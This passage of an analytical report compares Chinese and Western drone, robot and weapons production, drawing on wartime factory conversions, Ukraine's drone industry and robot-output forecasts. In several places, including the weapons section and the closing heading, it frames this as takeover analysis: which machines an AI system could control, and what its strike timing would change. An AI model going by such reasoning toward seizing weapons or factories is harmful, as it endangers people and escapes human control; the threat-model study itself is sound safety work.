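The West is in a stronger position with expensive weapons. *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement* (Klare, 2025) describes the United States buying large numbers of cheap, disposable drones alongside fewer, much more capable ones. At the high end, it already has the Reaper, which has been used in combat for years. China has similar aircraft, including the TB-001, but according to *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (Institute for the Study of War, 2026), the PLA thought in 2021 that its drone technology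 was inferior to America's overall. It saw swarms as an area where it could overtake the United States. China has probably narrowed the gap since then.

Long-range one-way attack drones are newer to American forces. Their main model, LUCAS, is SpektreWorks's copy of Iran's Shahed, and US forces have used it in the war with Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026). The first American squadron with such drones deployed to the Middle East only in December 2025, according to Seapower's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). Russia is the largest user of these drones, ahead of both China and the United States. At its 2025 rate of fire, it would have used up the 1,300 or so attack drones that the Pentagon sent to the Middle East in 2026 in less than ten days.

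Missile stocks can also run down fast. Urbanski reports that the United States used about half its Patriot interceptors in the Iran war, partly against drones that cost a few thousand dollars each, and that replacing them will take four to five years. By comparison, Drone Dominance gave its suppliers less than five months to deliver. A large stock of advanced missiles is therefore a strong advantage at the start of a war, but the advantage shrinks as the missiles are used. China is ahead in medium-range land-based missiles because a treaty with Moscow kept the United States from deploying them until 2019.

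The United States and its allies have many more crewed stealth fighters than China. China's navy has more warships than the US Navy, but the American fleet is heavier in total and has 11 aircraft carriers to China's three.

| Class | Who leads in weapons held now | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Small attack drones | Ukraine and Russia; between China and the United States, probably China | Low, as China's stock is unknown |
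| Long-range one-way attack drones | Russia | High |
| Large reusable drones | United States | Moderate |
| Armed ground robots | Probably China among the two, in small numbers | Low |
| Land-based medium-range missiles | China | High |
| Stealth fighters | United States and allies | High |
| Warships | China by number, United States by tonnage and carriers | High |

Nearly all of these weapons still need people. A pilot steers each FPV drone, a ground crew flies each Reaper, and a carrier needs thousands of sailors. This makes the West's lead in large weapons less important in a takeover analysis, since an AI system that controlled a carrier's computers would still depend on its crew. Small drones may be the first to operate without pilots. The Pentagon wants the drones it buys under Drone Dominance to be "artificial intelligence-enabled", according to DCMA. Engineers at the large Chinese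 state electronics group that makes the 96-drone swarm say its drones can finish a mission together without a signal. If that works in combat, where an enemy jams radios and shoots back, a software change could turn a stock of 200,000 small drones into a largely automated force without any new factory.

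## What happened when civilian industry was turned to war

An army can change the weapons it already has with new software, but it needs factories to replace the ones it uses up. How quickly civilian factories could do that depends on how long conversion takes and what share of them can be converted. The best evidence comes from companies that have switched production: American carmakers in the Second World War, Ukrainian drone makers since 2022, and the car companies that made masks and ventilators in 2020.

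### American car plants, 1940 to 1945

When American industry turned to war production in the Second World War, the amount of conversion depended heavily on the product. *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026), a study for a Washington defence think tank, explains that converted plants made most of the trucks and jeeps. Munitions needed entirely new plants because few commercial factories did similar work, while aircraft and tanks needed a mixture of old and new plants.

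Before the United States entered the war, carmakers said only 10 or 15 per cent of their machine tools could make munitions. Union leaders and the machine-tool industry said 50 per cent. By June 1942 about 66 per cent of the tools were doing war work, according to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces. The carmakers had a motive to guess low, since they were having their most prosperous years since 1929 and didn't want to stop selling cars.

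Even so, carmakers' existing tools could do only part of the work. Geschelin (1942), in *Conversion for War*, counted 93 operations to make a connecting rod for an Allison aircraft engine, compared with 25 for a Cadillac's. Carmakers therefore needed much new machinery, and often new buildings too. Buick, Studebaker and Chevrolet built new plants for aircraft engines, partly because no company would give up its car sales unless its rivals did the same. Of the money spent on aircraft plants under the Air Forces' supervision, 61 per cent went on machinery and equipment and 35 per cent on buildings, so even an unlimited supply of empty car factories would have saved only about a third of the cost.

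The official history also gives average times for different kinds of change:

| Change | Average time to full production |
|---|---|
| New aircraft assembly plant | 31 months (first acceptable aircraft after 18) |
| Expansion of a working aircraft plant | 21 months |
| Switch from one type of aircraft to another | 28 months |
| New aircraft-engine plant | 23 months |
| Conversion of a car-engine factory to aircraft engines | About 23 months |

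Converting a car-engine factory took about as long as building a new engine plant, because making the special machinery took as long as constructing the building. Most of these times are measured to full production, so they overstate the conversion delay. But even producing a first aircraft took 18 months, three times as long as a six-month delay.

In December 1942 the new bomber plants at Tulsa, Fort Worth, Kansas City and Omaha were finished but working at 20 per cent of capacity or less. According to the official history, the country had enough factory space, and deliveries were late because of poor management and shortages of labour and materials. Managers were especially scarce. The five leading aircraft makers averaged 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 five years later, according to *The Production Record*, the next chapter of the same history.

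Workers also had to learn unfamiliar jobs. Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023) summarises research by the economic historian Alexander Field, who found that output per hour in American manufacturing fell in 1942 as factories changed products. It improved in 1943 with practice, then fell again in 1944 when a second round of product changes began. Total output still rose greatly, but only because the country put far more people and machines to work. Field adds that manufacturers scrapped most of their wartime tools afterwards because each tool could do only one or a few jobs. Modern factories may convert more easily because they can reprogram robot arms, but they would still need new grippers, moulds and test equipment.

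Until Pearl Harbor, the US government mostly had to bargain with manufacturers. Congress funded 4,000 aircraft in the summer of 1940, but seven weeks later the War Department had signed contracts for only 33, because manufacturers were holding out for better terms on profits and tax. In May 1941 officials ordered a 20 per cent cut in car production, to begin in August. Carmakers used the months before then to stockpile steel and build more cars than ever. The government did not order a complete halt to passenger-car production until January 1942, when the country was at war.

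The industry finished most of its conversion by June, about five months after the halt. That is close to a six-month delay, but it leaves out earlier preparation. Carmakers had been building plants for military work since 1940 and already had $4 billion of it at the time of Pearl Harbor. Some other manufacturers had practised through "educational orders", small peacetime contracts that taught a company to make a weapon. Wanek reports that the gunmaker Winchester thought its order had brought full production of the M1 rifle forward by a year.

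### Willow Run

The most famous product of this effort was Ford's Willow Run bomber factory in Michigan. Ford built it on farmland with government money rather than converting a car plant, and applied its experience of mass production to making bombers.

In January 1941 Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of manufacturing, visited Consolidated Aircraft in San Diego, which was building the B-24 bomber largely by hand. Overnight, he sketched a plant that would finish one bomber an hour, according to Sherman and Shackman in *Willow Run's Glory Days*. Ford took about three years to reach that rate.

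| Date | Months after ground-breaking | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| April 1941 | 0 | Ford breaks ground |
| November 1941 | 7 | Production begins |
| September 1942 | 17 | First complete bomber |
| January 1943 | 21 | 31 bombers in the month |
| June 1943 | 26 | 190 bombers in the month |
| March 1944 | 35 | 453 bombers in the month |

*Willow Run Bomber Plant*, an account by The Henry Ford museum, dates the plant's record month of production to April 1944. The official history gives a lower peak of 428 bombers in August 1944, perhaps because it leaves out the kits of parts that Ford sent to other companies for assembly.

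The building went up quickly, but equipping it was slow. Ford needed more than 30,000 metal-stamping dies, as many as eight or nine new car models would need, and had to redesign parts that Consolidated had never meant for mass production. By early 1942 workers could find no rooms to rent within 15 miles, and some lived in tents. The military also kept changing the design, and each change required expensive alterations to an assembly line built for a fixed product. By September 1943 the Air Forces' procurement staff were so worried that they suggested that the government take over the plant.

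Ford took about as long to build its first bomber as the average new assembly plant, but it reached mass production later than most other aircraft makers. The approach eventually worked. The price of a B-24 fell from $238,000 in 1942 to $137,000 in 1944, and Willow Run built 8,685, including kits. Just as Ford was planning to make 650 a month, the government cut its order because it wanted the newer B-29, which other companies made.

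Willow Run is a poor guide to small drones, because each B-24 built there had more than a million parts. It's more relevant to large military aircraft, which need special tools and thousands of trained workers. The building's later history shows how much it helps to already know how to make the product. General Motors took over Willow Run in 1953 after a fire destroyed its own transmission plant, and was making transmissions there after a twelve-week conversion.

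### Ukraine's drone workshops

Ukraine had almost no drone industry to convert. In February 2022 it had about 3,000 drones and similar machines, nearly all imported fully assembled from China, according to ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones*, an interview with Cat Buchatskiy of the military research group Snake Island. By early 2026 it was making about 4 million FPV drones a year and assembling 99 per cent of its drones itself.

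Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* gives a lower total, about 3 million FPV drones in 2025, up from 3,000–5,000 in 2022. The two sources differ more on capacity. ChinaTalk puts it at up to 5 million a year, and Just Security at more than 8 million. The production figures are probably more reliable, because a workshop can raise its stated capacity by counting tables and shifts it has not yet added. By either source's production figures, output grew several hundredfold within about four years.

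Soviet-era arms factories contributed little because much of their equipment was obsolete. Most of the new industry's people came from civilian companies, especially software firms. The state promised to buy drones, so they switched without being ordered to, and more than 500 companies now make drones.

Small workshops could do this because an FPV drone is simple and made from parts that hobbyists can buy. Workers attach motors, propellers and electronics to a carbon-fibre frame, without needing thousands of dies. A new company could start with a few people and a box of Chinese components. Denain and Rivière note that production started in workshops, without purpose-built factories, and went on to pass 2 million a year.

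Buchatskiy says that the largest FPV drone makers still needed two to three years to scale up, and that many now work in large plants, some underground. One plant she describes makes 10,000 drones a month. At that rate, 34 plants could make 4 million a year, so even a very large wartime drone industry can be small compared with the car industry.

Moving the production of parts to Ukraine has been much harder. Ukrainian companies can wind motors and assemble battery packs, but they still import the magnets and cells. A finished Chinese motor can cost less than its parts bought separately. Buchatskiy thinks China sets prices this way to stop Ukrainians from learning to make components, though ordinary economies of scale may explain some of the difference. Ukraine is at an earlier stage with circuit boards, starting with university degrees in how to manufacture them.

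Chinese suppliers have given Russia a faster route by letting its companies buy whole assembly lines for components and move them to Russia, according to Buchatskiy. Component production can therefore move in wartime if a country with the machines and skills is willing to sell them. Western countries could not count on such sales in a war with China.

### Masks and ventilators in 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic provided two more recent examples, both in peacetime. In China, the car and battery maker BYD began producing face masks in February 2020, less than three weeks after it set up a team for the job. By mid-March it reported making 5 million a day on machines it had largely designed and built itself. In the United States, General Motors partnered with Ventec, a small ventilator company, in the second half of March. The first ventilators left a GM electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana, in mid-April,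 and the partners completed a government order for 30,000 around the start of September.

Both companies therefore had a first product within about a month, but they had chosen products that suited a quick start. Masks are simple, and Ventec already had a working ventilator design, so GM mainly had to supply space, workers and purchasing staff who could find hundreds of different parts in large quantities. On 27 March President Trump used emergency powers to order GM to make ventilators, but the work had already begun, so the order probably mattered less than the guaranteed sale.

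Material shortages and slow approval caused mask makers more trouble than a lack of factory space. The fabric that filters air in a mask ran short worldwide. BYD also sold tighter-fitting N95 masks to California, but American regulators didn't certify them until June, months after the company had shown it could make masks by the million. Drone makers face similar delays at inspection, though an army losing a war might skip inspection.

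### What a civilian factory leaves out

A converted drone plant would produce aircraft without warheads. Each attack drone also needs an explosive charge and a fuse that detonates it at the target without endangering the crew. The United States had six munitions arsenals between the world wars, and Wanek reports that they could supply only 10 per cent of the war material for an army of a million.

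If China made the 500,000 drones a month that Bloomberg Intelligence thinks possible, it might have more trouble making enough reliable fuses than enough explosive. With 1 kilogram in each drone, it would need 6,000 tonnes of explosive a year, enough to fill about 600,000 large artillery shells at 10 kilograms each. That seems manageable for a country with a large arms industry. It would also need 6 million fuses a year, and there is little public evidence of how many it could make.

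Military drones also need different radios from consumer ones. A consumer drone can use standard frequencies, but an enemy will jam any frequency it expects drones to use. Buchatskiy says that Ukrainian soldiers almost always replace the factory-fitted video transmitter, because nobody can predict which frequency will work when the drone reaches the front. Just Security reports that some brigades rework up to half the drones they receive.

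The US Army Air Forces did much the same with bombers. They sent finished aircraft to separate modification centres so that the assembly lines didn't have to stop for every change. The centres most often added guns, armour, radios or target-finding equipment, and at their peak they employed more than 45,000 people. In both wars, weapons could still need a lot of work between leaving the factory and being used.

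Once targeting software works, an army can copy it to every compatible drone without a production line. Developing it is slower, because engineers have to test it against real jamming and camouflage. Ukraine's engineers get results from combat units and send back modified drones within weeks. A country at peace can run exercises, but its engineers won't know exactly how a future enemy will respond.

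Crews and tactics can take longer to develop than the drones. Some Ukrainian soldiers had experimented with DJI quadcopters since 2014, but Buchatskiy dates the boom in FPV drones to the summer of 2023, well over a year into the full-scale invasion. Before that, a soldier who wanted to fly drones had to persuade the army that they were worth using. China's army has the advantage of having watched this war, but it can't train pilots that way.

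An AI system that could fly the drones itself would still need people or machines to attach the explosives, charge the batteries and carry the drones to where they were needed.

### How far the cases apply to China

The cases differ enormously in speed, from weeks to years, and the product explains most of the difference.

| Case | What switched | First output | Large-scale output | What ran short | Who decided |
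|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft engines | Carmakers' skills, tools and some plants | No average given | About 23 months | Special machinery | Companies until 1942, then the government |
| Willow Run | Ford's production methods, in a new plant | 17 months | 35 months | Tooling, workers, housing | Ford, under government contract |
| Ukrainian FPV drones | Civilian workers and workshops | No clear date | 2–3 years for the largest makers | Imported parts | Private companies, with the state as buyer |
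| BYD masks | Staff and factory space | Under 3 weeks | About 6 weeks | Filter fabric | BYD |
| GM ventilators | An electronics plant | About 4 weeks | About 5 months for 30,000 | Parts | GM, then also the government |

Companies switched within weeks when they could buy the parts and the new product was simple or had a proven design. When they needed special machinery, reaching full production took nearly two years or more, even during a world war with almost unlimited money. Every company also had a reliable buyer.

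Switching a Chinese camera-drone plant to FPV drones would be more like GM's switch to ventilators than like Willow Run. The plant would already have trained workers, as well as Chinese suppliers for the motors, batteries and electronics that Ukraine had to find abroad. FPV drones are simpler than modern camera drones, and their designs are widely known. The plant could probably produce its first FPV drones within one to three months, and a six-month delay looks cautious for the aircraft alone. None of the cases shows what share of China's output could switch, though the American tool dispute is a reason to distrust low estimates from companies that would rather keep their civilian customers.

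Car plants would be slower to convert. Denain and Rivière estimate that refitting a Western car plant takes 6 to 10 months, using the example of a Ford plant in Louisville that switched from petrol cars to electric ones. Switching a Chinese car plant to long-range attack drones would be a bigger change, requiring new tooling for the airframe and a supply of small engines, so it would probably take a year or more to reach volume production. Most of the plant's heavy presses and welding robots would be of little use for small drones, but its battery and electronics suppliers could help a great deal.

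China would probably lose less time bargaining with manufacturers than the United States did in 1940 and 1941. Its National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 gives the state broad powers to requisition civilian resources in an emergency, and many large manufacturers already depend on official goodwill. The state could use these powers to clear civilian orders from a production line, but any specialised machines needed would still take just as long to make.

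China's large plants may have more trouble when designs change. In December 1940 Walter Reuther, a union leader, proposed that American car plants make 500 fighter aircraft a day. The official history argues that mass-producing the designs of 1940 might have been disastrous, because aircraft were improving so quickly. Drones now change even faster, and a plant with expensive moulds and an automated line makes them most cheaply when the design stays the same. China could reduce the problem by mass-producing a standard airframe and letting military workshops fit the radio, camera and warhead, but those workshops would need thousands of technicians in addition to the factory workers.

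## Estimates of how fast robot and drone output could grow

Past conversions show how long factories take to switch products, but not how much an industry could make after several years of heavy demand. Denain and Rivière estimated this in April 2026 for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. In their scenario, robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, so buyers want far more of them than factories can make and funding does not limit production. Ordinary engineers, managers and workers still run the expansion.

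### Growth before and after a demand shock

Their starting point is how fast output grew between 2022 and 2025. The yearly growth figures in the table follow from their doubling times.

| Product | Doubling time, 2022–2025 | Growth per year | Doubling time after a demand shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 6 months | 4-fold | Not given |
| Four-legged robots | 10 months | 2.3-fold | 5–8 months |
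| Drones | 33 months | 1.29-fold | 10–16 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 42 months | 1.22-fold | 10–16 months |
| Robot arms | 98 months | 1.09-fold | 10–16 months |

Denain and Rivière distrust the humanoid trend because it starts from small numbers, but it has held so far. Doubling every six months from 16,000 in 2025 implies about 39,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, and Counterpoint counted just over 38,000. A Chinese industry committee claims much faster growth, with more than 40,000 shipped from China in the first half of 2026 alone (Tao and Zhang, 2026, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*).

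If the trends continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoid robots and 312 million drones in 2031. These figures seem to be running totals rather than yearly output, since drone output that doubles every 33 months would reach only about 73 million a year by 2031.

Denain and Rivière estimate the effect of a demand shock (a sudden, large and lasting rise in orders) by comparing yearly growth before and after six past shocks. A multiplier of 1.25 means output grew by 25 per cent a year. I added the last column, which divides one multiplier by the other.

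| Case | Before | After | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.65 |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.24 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.74 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.45 |
| World FPV drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.19 |

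The study summarises its results as an acceleration of 1.4 to 2.2 times in the most comparable cases. That range fits four of the six rows in the table and leaves out rubber and FPV drones. Excluding rubber is easy to justify, because the industry started from almost nothing and still took four years to build. Excluding FPV drones is harder to justify, because they are the only product in the table that the study is meant to forecast.

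The FPV row's multiplier of 1.32 also looks too low for FPV drones. Ukraine alone went from a few thousand of them in 2022 to about 3 million in 2025, roughly a ninefold rise each year. The row probably describes the whole drone market, since 1.32 is much closer to the 1.29 for drones of every kind. If so, a war can multiply output of one small product hundreds of times while only slightly speeding up growth in the total. The 1.29 would already include the Ukraine war's effect, so applying a further 1.4 to 2.2 means assuming that the next shock would add much more than that war did.

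The omission mainly affects the low end of the forecast. Denain and Rivière suppose that the shock arrives at the end of 2027, when drone output would be about 26.5 million a year on current trends. Three years later it would be

26.5 million × (1.29 × acceleration)³

An acceleration of 1.4 gives about 155 million drones a year and 2.2 gives about 600 million, which matches the estimated range of 150 to 600 million. The acceleration of 1.19 in the FPV row gives about 95 million.

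### Factories and workers

The time needed to build new factories limits how fast output can grow. In China, a rushed build can take 6 to 9 months, though 10 to 12 is more usual. Tesla's Shanghai plant produced trial cars eight months after ground-breaking. Outside China, a comparable project usually takes two years or more. Refitting an existing car plant takes 6 to 10 months, which could save a Western company more than a year but would save a Chinese company little or no time.

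Denain and Rivière estimate the floor space needed from RoboFab, a humanoid robot factory run by the American company Agility Robotics. It covers 70,000 square feet and makes 150 to 500 robots a year, but Agility's target is 10,000. They assume it could realistically make about 6,000 a year, or 0.09 per square foot, close to the 0.1 cars per square foot that a car plant makes. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, the area of roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

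Denain and Rivière estimate that those plants would need 40,000 to 120,000 workers, by analogy with battery and car factories. This may be far too low. Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, and at the same number of workers per square foot the plants would need almost 800,000. Denain and Rivière acknowledge that RoboFab's staffing is above the car industry's, and they expect economies of scale to reduce it. But even 800,000 workers would be less than 1 per cent of China's factory workforce, so a shortage of labour is unlikely to stop China.

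### Precision reducers

Parts are a tighter limit for humanoids than floor space. Denain and Rivière divide the world's yearly output of each component by the number that one robot needs. Cameras, bearings and wiring, like batteries, are too plentiful to hold robot makers back. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes in the joints:

- 3 million planetary reducers ÷ 6 per robot = 500,000 humanoids a year
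- 2 million cycloidal reducers ÷ 4 per robot = 500,000 humanoids a year
- 12 million harmonic reducers ÷ 12 per robot = 1 million humanoids a year

Planetary reducers go into load-bearing joints such as the thighs, cycloidal ones often into the elbows, and harmonic ones into tight spaces such as the wrists. Planetary and cycloidal reducers limit output to the same number of humanoids, so doubling the output of only one type would add no robots unless designers could use it in place of the other. The next limits are torque sensors and high-resolution encoders (which measure a joint's position), each of which would allow 1.25 million humanoids. Planetary roller screws would allow 1.5 million, and servo motors about 4.5 million.

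These ceilings all assume that robot makers get the entire world supply, which they won't. The roughly 600,000 new industrial robots built each year, with about six joints each, already need more than 3 million reducers. Dexterous hands would lower the ceilings further. Tesla's latest Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more.

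The estimate for harmonic reducers may also be too high. CFi.CN's *人形机器人爆发 谐波减速器国产替代加速* (2026) puts the 2026 capacity of Harmonic Drive Systems, the Japanese market leader, at 3.47 million, so other companies would have to make more than 8 million for the total to reach 12 million. If the true total is nearer 5 million, harmonic reducers would limit humanoids to about 420,000 a year and become the tightest of the three constraints.

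Reducers are not limiting production yet. If makers ship about 54,000 humanoids in 2026, output could still grow ninefold before reaching the ceiling of 500,000. On the current trend that would happen in early 2028, so later growth depends heavily on how fast reducer makers expand. Denain and Rivière consider a doubling from 2025 levels by 2028 and a quadrupling by 2030 reasonable minimums, which would require growth of 26 and 32 per cent a year. China's output of robot reducers rose by 44.4 per cent in the first three quarters of 2026, according to official statistics cited in *机器人减速器上市公司持续推进产品研发* (Wang, 2026). That is faster than either minimum requires, but the figure covers only China and doesn't separate the types of reducer.

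Company reports are more mixed. According to Huxiu's *宇树自研减速器，绿的谐波开始准备“Plan B”* (2026), the Chinese maker Laifual shipped 239,500 harmonic reducers in the first half of 2026, up 112 per cent, while its cost per unit fell by 27 per cent. It was using 95 per cent of its capacity and had orders for more than 400,000. Green Harmonic, by contrast, has postponed a plant that would make another million reducers a year from the end of 2026 to the end of 2028. Huxiu attributes the delay to rapid changes in robot design, which have led Green Harmonic to spend money on lines that can switch between models, and to customers such as Unitree developing their own reducers, rather than to weak demand. Supply is also growing outside mainland China. *Humanoid robot demand boosts planetary gear reducers* (Liao, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company Apex Dynamics regards planetary reducers as a key source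 of growth.

### The estimates for 2030

If a shock came at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière expect that reducer makers would increase output 10- to 30-fold by the end of 2030. Building factories would take up much of 2028, leaving about two years of full-speed production for legged robots. Their final estimates are worldwide annual production rates at the end of 2030.

| Product | Achievable | Plausible but harder | Would need unusual luck or effort |
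|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Above 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Makers of humanoids and four-legged robots compete for the same parts. By the study's figures, a four-legged robot needs about four planetary reducers, so 5 million humanoids and 8 million four-legged robots would together need 62 million reducers, about 21 times current output. At the top of the middle column, 10 million humanoids and 15 million four-legged robots would need 120 million reducers, or 40 times current output. The world could reach one of those upper figures, but probably not both.

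Drone production depends least on new factories, as Ukraine's workshops showed. Denain and Rivière expect propellers, and possibly chips, to eventually become the main limit, but propellers are much easier to make than precision reducers. Their estimate of 100 to 200 million drones a year is 6 to 12 times the 2025 output. It is the most believable of their estimates, because output would nearly reach it even with the weak acceleration in the FPV row.

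Feldmann and Keselman (2025) make a far bolder estimate in *Factories First*, an essay that urges the US government to order small drones in bulk. They claim that Chinese civilian manufacturers could retool in under a year to make a billion armed drones annually, using less than 5 per cent of China's battery output. But on their own assumptions, a billion drones would need about 250 million kWh of cells, which is about 16 per cent of China's output and 8 per cent of what its plants could make at full capacity.

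They also compare assembly work by counting parts. An optimised FPV drone has about ten parts and a car about 30,000, so a billion drones would have 10 billion parts, compared with 300 billion in the 10 million cars that America builds each year. That is about 3 per cent, not the roughly 1 per cent they give. Either figure suggests that assembly would not limit production. The comparison doesn't show that anyone could obtain the moulds, motor-winding machines and test equipment within a year, and a billion drones would be more than 60 times world output in 2025.

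### A billion humanoids from car plants

The largest estimate for humanoids comes from Benjamin Todd, who writes about the effects of AI. In 2025, Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, calculated how many robots the world's car industry could make, measured by weight:

90 million cars × 1,500 kg × 50% ÷ 80 kg per robot ≈ 840 million robots a year

The 50 per cent is a guess at how efficiently a car plant could switch to robots. Todd rounds the result to a billion and thinks the industry might reach it in under five years. He expects enough demand because a $10,000 robot that works around the clock for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour, before maintenance, electricity and computing.

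Todd's figure is about a hundred times the Epoch study's 5 to 10 million. About a factor of ten comes from Todd's converting car output to robots by weight, which gives more than nine robots for every car. Car plants make about 0.1 cars per square foot and humanoid plants might make 0.09 robots per square foot, so an estimate based on floor space gives about 80 million humanoids from converting all the world's car factories.

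Most of the remaining factor of ten comes from components. A car industry can supply plenty of steel, wiring and batteries, but 840 million humanoids would need 5 billion planetary reducers, nearly 1,700 times current output. Todd warns that some other input, such as a type of sensor, could become the bottleneck. Part of the gap also comes from the time allowed, which is up to five years for Todd and three for Denain and Rivière. If output kept growing at the wartime rate of American fighter planes, two more years would turn 10 million humanoids into about 78 million, so the extra time alone can't explain the gap.

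Todd's essay also describes a much slower path. If companies cannot use car plants, and output doubles every year, a pace Tesla managed for many years with cars, growing from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes about 17 years. At 30 per cent growth a year, which he treats as a lower bound, it would take about 44 years. One reader expected 20 years, arguing that parts and logistics limit factories more than assembly space does, and that each robot's many joints need careful calibration. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* allowed 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots.

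Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, thought faster growth was possible. In a comment on Todd's essay, he guessed that people working with the urgency of the Second World War could go from making 10,000 humanoids a year to a billion in five years. He cited combat-aircraft production, which rose tenfold in one to two years and then roughly doubled each year. But that pattern, with two years of tenfold growth and three of doubling, would turn 10,000 into only 8 million, which is within the range that Denain and Rivière find plausible. Todd replied that tenfold growth for five years running sounded like a lot, and that the wartime aircraft industry had not quite achieved it.

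They also discussed what would happen if superintelligent AI, far more capable than any person, directed the work. Kokotajlo imagined it studying two decades of records from carmakers and robotics companies and then, within a week, writing a plan to refit factories. The refit would take six months, after which the factories would make about a million robots a year. He expected output to reach a billion a year within about a year of such AI appearing. Todd agreed that a further fivefold speed-up was plausible. Another commenter suspected that a modern robot factory differs more from a car plant than a 1940s aircraft factory did. Cars and humanoid robots share batteries, motors, electronics and sensors, but few of these are scarce.

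### China's lead after three years of equal demand

None of these estimates separates China from the West, but the building times allow a rough projection. Suppose that demand for humanoids jumps equally on both sides. I assume that:

- Chinese companies start at 50,000 humanoids a year and American and European ones at 2,500, roughly in line with shipments in 2026.
- New factories take nine months in China and two years in the West, while refitting a Western car plant takes nine months.
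- Output stays flat until the factories open and then quadruples every year, as humanoid output has done recently.
- Both sides can get all the parts they need.

With a starting output of Q and a delay of d years, output after t years is Q × 4^(t − d). For China, output after three years is 50,000 × 4^2.25, or about 1.13 million.

| Yearly output of humanoids | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
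|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 50,000 | 71,000 | 283,000 | 1,131,000 |
| West, with new plants | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| West, with refitted plants | 2,500 | 3,500 | 14,000 | 57,000 |
| China's lead over new Western plants | 20 to 1 | 28 to 1 | 113 to 1 | 113 to 1 |
| China's lead over refitted Western plants | 20 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 20 to 1 |

If output quadruples each year, starting 15 months later reduces Western output relative to China's by a factor of 4^1.25, or about 5.7, and the West never makes this up while both sides grow at the same rate. If output only doubled each year, the factor would be about 2.4. Refitting car plants avoids this loss but leaves China's original lead, so the gap in output still grows from 47,500 robots a year to more than a million.

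The assumption of flat output understates what the West could make, because some Western plants have room to grow. RoboFab could reach several thousand robots a year without a new building. The assumption about parts overstates what both sides could make. China's third-year output alone would need 6.8 million planetary reducers, more than twice current world production.

For drones, where the building delay matters less, nearly all the gap comes from China's higher starting output. Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that China makes 500,000 drones a month, or 6 million a year. DroneXL (2026), citing a Forbes column, puts the combined output of about 500 American companies at under 100,000 a year. I assume Chinese output grows 1.8-fold a year, the low end of the wartime range. The table compares this with an American industry that grows equally fast and with the path that Feldmann and Keselman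 think possible. That path reaches 1 million drones a year after 12 months and 10 million in the third year. I interpolated its second-year figure.

| Yearly output of drones | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 6 million | 10.8 million | 19.4 million | 35 million |
| United States, equal growth | 100,000 | 180,000 | 324,000 | 583,000 |
| United States, Feldmann and Keselman | 100,000 | 1 million | 3.2 million | 10 million |
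| China's lead, equal growth | 60 to 1 | 60 to 1 | 60 to 1 | 60 to 1 |
| China's lead, Feldmann and Keselman | 60 to 1 | 11 to 1 | 6 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |

The faster American path would require much larger orders than any government has placed. *Uncle Sam Wants GM And Ford To Build Drones* (Chilton, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to buy about 250,000 small attack drones in total by the end of 2027, and that neither GM nor Ford would assemble complete drones under the deals it is discussing with them. Feldmann and Keselman think the United States could be making 100 million drones a year by the fifth year. The motors for that many drones would need 2,000 to 6,000 tonnes of magnets, one to three times what Tollast expected all European plants to make in 2025.

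### AI direction, self-building robots and war

Denain and Rivière deliberately leave out the effect of superintelligent AI directing production. Forethought argues that AI could raise physical output tenfold within a few years just by directing human workers better. Over three years, that would be a little over twofold a year, slower than American fighter production grew in the Second World War. But the whole economy would grow at that rate, whereas fighter production could take workers and materials from other industries. If both sides had such AI, the ratios in the tables might hardly change. If only the United States had it, better planning might shorten American building times to match China's, though it would not immediately close a gap of 20 to 1.

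The other major omission is robots that build robots. Denain and Rivière expect this feedback to shorten their timelines, but only after factories have made many capable robots. Forethought estimates that fully automated factories and robots could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology. Four-legged robots might double faster after a shock, in five to eight months, because a single product can draw on the existing economy to grow. Once robot makers had used up the spare workers and materials, the rate of copying would matter more. China would then have an advantage if its robots were as capable as Western ones, since it would start with more of them.

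The projections also assume that nobody bombs the factories. If a country could rebuild as fast as it first built, losing half its plants would set it back by one doubling, which is six months for humanoids at the rate assumed above and about 14 months for drones. Large plants would be easier targets than Ukraine's scattered workshops, so they might be a poor choice in a war even though they are the cheapest way to make drones in peacetime.

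A blockade or embargo could stop growth. CSIS warns that a single Chinese restriction on magnets could disrupt both civilian and military drone production, and RUSI (2025) reports that China was already limiting or closely checking Ukraine's access to them. If one side controlled the other's supply of motors, their output would not grow at the same rate even if demand were equal.

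## Factories or weapons as the measure in takeover analysis

Takeover scenarios already include industrial growth, but seldom a comparison of Chinese and Western factories. They also differ on when an AI system would need machines and for what. The timing matters because an AI that strikes suddenly can use only the machines that already exist, while one that can wait for years can also use whatever factories make in the meantime.

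### What the scenarios count

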